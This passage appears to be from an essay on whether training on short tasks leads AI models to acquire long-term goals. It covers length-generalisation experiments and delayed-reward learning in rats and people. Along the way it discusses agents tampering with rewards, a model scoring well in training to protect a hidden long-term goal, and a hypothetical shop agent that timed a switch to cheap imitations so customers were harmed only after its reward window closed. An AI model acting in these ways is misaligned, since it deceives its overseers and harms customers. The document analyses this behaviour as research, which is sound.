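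One objection is that fraud by its own agent costs a company money, so the company has good reason to fix the cause instead of penalising the cases it finds. The reply is that penalising known cases takes little effort and makes the visible problem go away, and that a careful company may lose business to a less careful one. This seems plausible for subtle tampering, but the objection is stronger for obvious tampering, as Cursor's corrections to its coding agent's rewards show.

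#### When a long-term goal protects itself

In the other mechanism, a model already has some long-term goal and scores well in training to protect it, like the shop agent that pursued profit to keep its desire for market share. Almost any long-term goal could lead to high scores this way, but few short-term goals would, apart from the goal of scoring well. The reply's writer estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious and stubborn problem.

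Training changes a network in small steps from where it starts and doesn't draw goals at random, so the large number of suitable long-term goals doesn't by itself make a model likely to acquire one. The model would have to acquire both the goal and the understanding needed to protect it before protecting it could earn any reward. A model that already seeks high scores directly would gain nothing from acquiring such a goal. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about its own training, which suggests that some of the necessary understanding now exists.

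### Training on short problems and succeeding at long ones

If goals carry over to longer periods, skills probably must too, and the evidence about skills is much better. *h1* tested whether a model could learn to solve long problems from only short ones. The researchers chained together school-level questions from GSM8K, with each answer supplying a number for the next question.

In their example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, so she earns $10. In the next question, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and her family gives her $45, so she needs another $5. In the last question, James writes a five-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives a reward only if its final answer is 1,040.

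The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version that received the same amount of training on single questions only.

| Questions in the chain | Original model | Trained on single questions | Trained on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
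| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The gains extended to chains longer than any in training, though success rates on those chains were very low. The order of training also mattered. Training only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths, did not produce the same improvement on long chains, even with the same compute.

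Getting better at single questions was not enough. If mistakes on different questions were independent, the original model would have solved 0.828², or 69%, of the two-question chains, but it solved only 35%. *h1* explains the difference with a second factor, the reliability with which a model carries results forward:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is still correct after question j, p is the accuracy on a single question, and σⱼ is the extra reliability needed at that point in the chain. The table implies that training raised p only from 0.83 to 0.86, but raised σ₂ from about 0.51 to 0.79. Most of the improvement on two-question chains therefore came from keeping track of earlier results. (Changing the numbers in a question may also have made some of the later questions harder, which would lower σ₂ for a different reason.)

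Some of this skill carried over to other subjects. Accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training on single questions reduced it to 12.4%. Accuracy on a test of understanding long documents rose from 35.0% to 37.9%. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition doubled from 5.1% to 10.5%, but that is an increase from only about 1.5 correct answers to 3.2 out of 30. Performance on geometry and on a simulated game fell slightly.

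*h1* also presents these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. On chains of six to eight questions, the trained model stayed well ahead of the original even when each had 128 attempts at every problem. This challenges the view that such training only makes existing abilities more common, although the test would have missed an ability that the original model showed once in several thousand attempts.

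#### Changing only the length of the task

Longer tasks are often more complicated as well, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. Kim, Cho and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University addressed this in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026). They built tasks that follow the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. One was Sudoku, which they could lengthen by leaving more cells empty. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, because the model rarely found a complete solution and the algorithm could not identify which actions had caused a failure.

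Reducing the number of decisions helped. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to do this on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The researchers let the model combine several steps into one action, or they divided the task into smaller goals. In Sudoku, for example, the model could fill several cells in one turn, or earn a reward for completing one of the nine boxes.

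Models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than those in training, an effect Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. The model did less well on puzzles that needed a solving technique absent from training. The main model had only 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's *horizon length*.

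The earlier arithmetic about chains of steps can explain much of this generalisation. Raising a model's accuracy on each cell from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing 45 cells from 10% to 64%. Training on shorter puzzles can therefore improve success on longer ones simply by making each step more reliable. This probably works especially well for Sudoku because the board shows everything the model needs for its next move, whereas the chains in *h1* require it to carry answers forward.

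Skills learned on short tasks don't always carry over to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model of the same size to imitate correct solutions to tasks with four actions. The model then completed every four-action task, but only 25% of those with eight actions and none with 16. Given a correct history up to that point, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time in the later part of the eight-action tasks. At that rate, four choices would all be right about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. In the later part of the 16-action tasks, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time, and at that rate 12 choices would all be right about once in 3,700 attempts.

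### Why longer competence is not a longer goal

In all these experiments, the model had the same aim on long tasks as on short ones. A chain of eight questions requires a correct final answer, just as a single question does, and a Sudoku with 45 empty cells requires a complete grid. The models became better at achieving this aim. The experiments measured how often they succeeded, but not whether they cared about anything that happened after the task.

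A model can use long-range forecasts to pursue short-term goals. Suppose the shop agent can forecast sales for five years but aims only to maximize profit on day 90. It predicts that replacing its products with cheap imitations would raise profit at once and drive customers away about a month later. So it makes the change on day 60, when the damage will come too late to affect its reward. A less capable agent with the same goal might make the change on day 10, lose customers within the quarter and learn not to repeat it.

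An agent that can't predict next year's profit can't choose actions for their effect on it, so it needs this skill to pursue that goal well. The skill also provides habits of thought that Carlsmith expects a model to use in pursuing a long-term goal. It therefore makes a longer-term goal more feasible, but doesn't give the model a reason to adopt one.

Researchers could separately measure how far into the future an agent's goals extend. They could train copies of an agent in simulated shops that run for 10, 30 or 90 days, with the same number of decisions and rewards in each. Near the end of its run, each copy would choose between an extra $100 before the deadline and $300 after it, with no instruction about which to prefer. If the copies nearly always took the $100, that would support Shah's prediction. If copies trained on longer episodes were more willing to wait, even for money that arrived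 after day 90, that would support Carlsmith's suspicion. Researchers could then move the deadline, without further training, to see whether a copy was responding to it or following a fixed habit.

### How animals learn from late outcomes

Animals face the same credit assignment problem and usually learn very little from late rewards. In 1948, G. Robert Grice taught rats to choose between a black and a white alley, and removed cues that might help them connect the choice with the food. The rats needed hundreds of trials to learn when the food came five seconds after the choice. Three of the five rats tested with a ten-second delay never learned.

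Whether rats learn from a delayed reward depends on the length of the delay and on what happens during it. In 1992 Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found that rats could learn to press a lever for food that arrived 32 seconds later, but not for food that arrived 64 seconds later. In 1979 David Lieberman and colleagues delayed rats' food by a minute or more after a choice in a maze. The rats learned which way to go only if the experimenters picked them up immediately after the choice. The interruption apparently made the choice stand out in memory, which made it easier to connect with the food. This is similar to the algorithms that assign credit through a remembered moment.

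Taste is an exception. In 1967 James Smith and Donald Roll gave rats sweetened water and made them ill with X-rays after delays of up to 24 hours. Rats irradiated within about six hours avoided the sweet water afterwards, while those irradiated a day later did not. The rats learned this from a single experience, over a delay nearly 700 times as long as the 32 seconds over which rats learned to press a lever.

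The rats could do this because they started with a strong bias about causes. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a noise whenever they drank. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, and rats that received an electric shock avoided the light and noise. A year later, Sam Revusky and Erwin Bedarf showed that after an illness rats avoid a new food more than a familiar one, even if they ate the familiar one more recently. A rat makes thousands of movements in six hours but may taste only one new food, so the bias leaves it with very few possible causes. The illness is also severe, and rats rarely become ill by chance. The shop, by contrast, has 40 plausible decisions and an outcome that depends mostly on luck.

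Taste aversion is also a case where a late outcome changes what an animal wants without giving it a long-term goal. The rat avoids the sweet water because it now tastes unpleasant, probably without any thought of being ill that evening. A reward that arrives months late might similarly make careful suppliers attractive to a model running a shop without making the model care about the end of the quarter.

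Rats may even need to discover that their tastes have changed. In a 1991 devaluation test, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after the animals had eaten the food. The rats began to press the lever less only after they had tasted the food again.

### How people pursue outcomes decades away

People routinely pursue goals that no late reward could have taught them. A student who enters medical school at 18 to become a surgeon may need well over a decade to get there. Credit assignment from the reward of becoming a surgeon cannot explain why she applied or studied, because she did both before she had ever received that reward.

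An aspiring surgeon learns from other people what surgeons do, imagines doing it, and finds the prospect appealing now. She then works backwards from the goal to qualifications, exams and this evening's reading. Each exam also gives her early rewards, such as marks, praise and permission to continue. Her study habits can grow from those rewards, while the career she imagines determines which exams she takes.

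Valuing future rewards may not require vividly imagining them. In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues tested K.C., a man whose brain injury had left him unable to imagine events in his own future. When they offered him hypothetical choices between money now and more money later, he valued the later money about as much as other people do. He seems to have needed only the knowledge that money would still be worth having. A language model has a lot of that kind of knowledge, whether or not it can imagine anything.

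This is good evidence that a mind can have long-term goals without first experiencing long-delayed rewards, but weaker evidence that a trained model will acquire such goals.

One difference is that the student already wants to be respected, secure and useful, and the imagined outcome of becoming a surgeon appeals because it promises all three. Evolution shaped such desires over roughly 10,000 generations of modern humans by favouring people whose children survived, an outcome that takes decades to arrive. People may not have to learn long-term goals from late rewards because their ancestors went through a very slow version of that training, across millions of lives in parallel.

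A model has no such history, but it has read what people with those desires wrote. Pretraining could therefore give it human-like long-term aims by imitation, without the rewards that originally produced those aims in people. Or it could only teach the model to describe such aims and act them out when a prompt calls for it. One way to distinguish these cases would be to test whether the model keeps pursuing an aim to its own disadvantage when nothing in its instructions mentions that aim.

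The student also remembers why she started and expects to be there when she qualifies. Many language models begin each task with no memory of the last one, and their developers may replace them within months. An agent that keeps notes can preserve an aim for longer, and a model could care about outcomes it will never see, as people do when they plant trees or write wills. But training on separate, short tasks gives a model little practice in carrying an aim from one task to the next.

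In another respect, a model may acquire long-term goals far more easily than a person. Telling a stranger to become a surgeon won't make her want to be one. But a developer can give a model a ten-year objective in one sentence, and training on short tasks that reward following instructions may be enough to make the model act on it.
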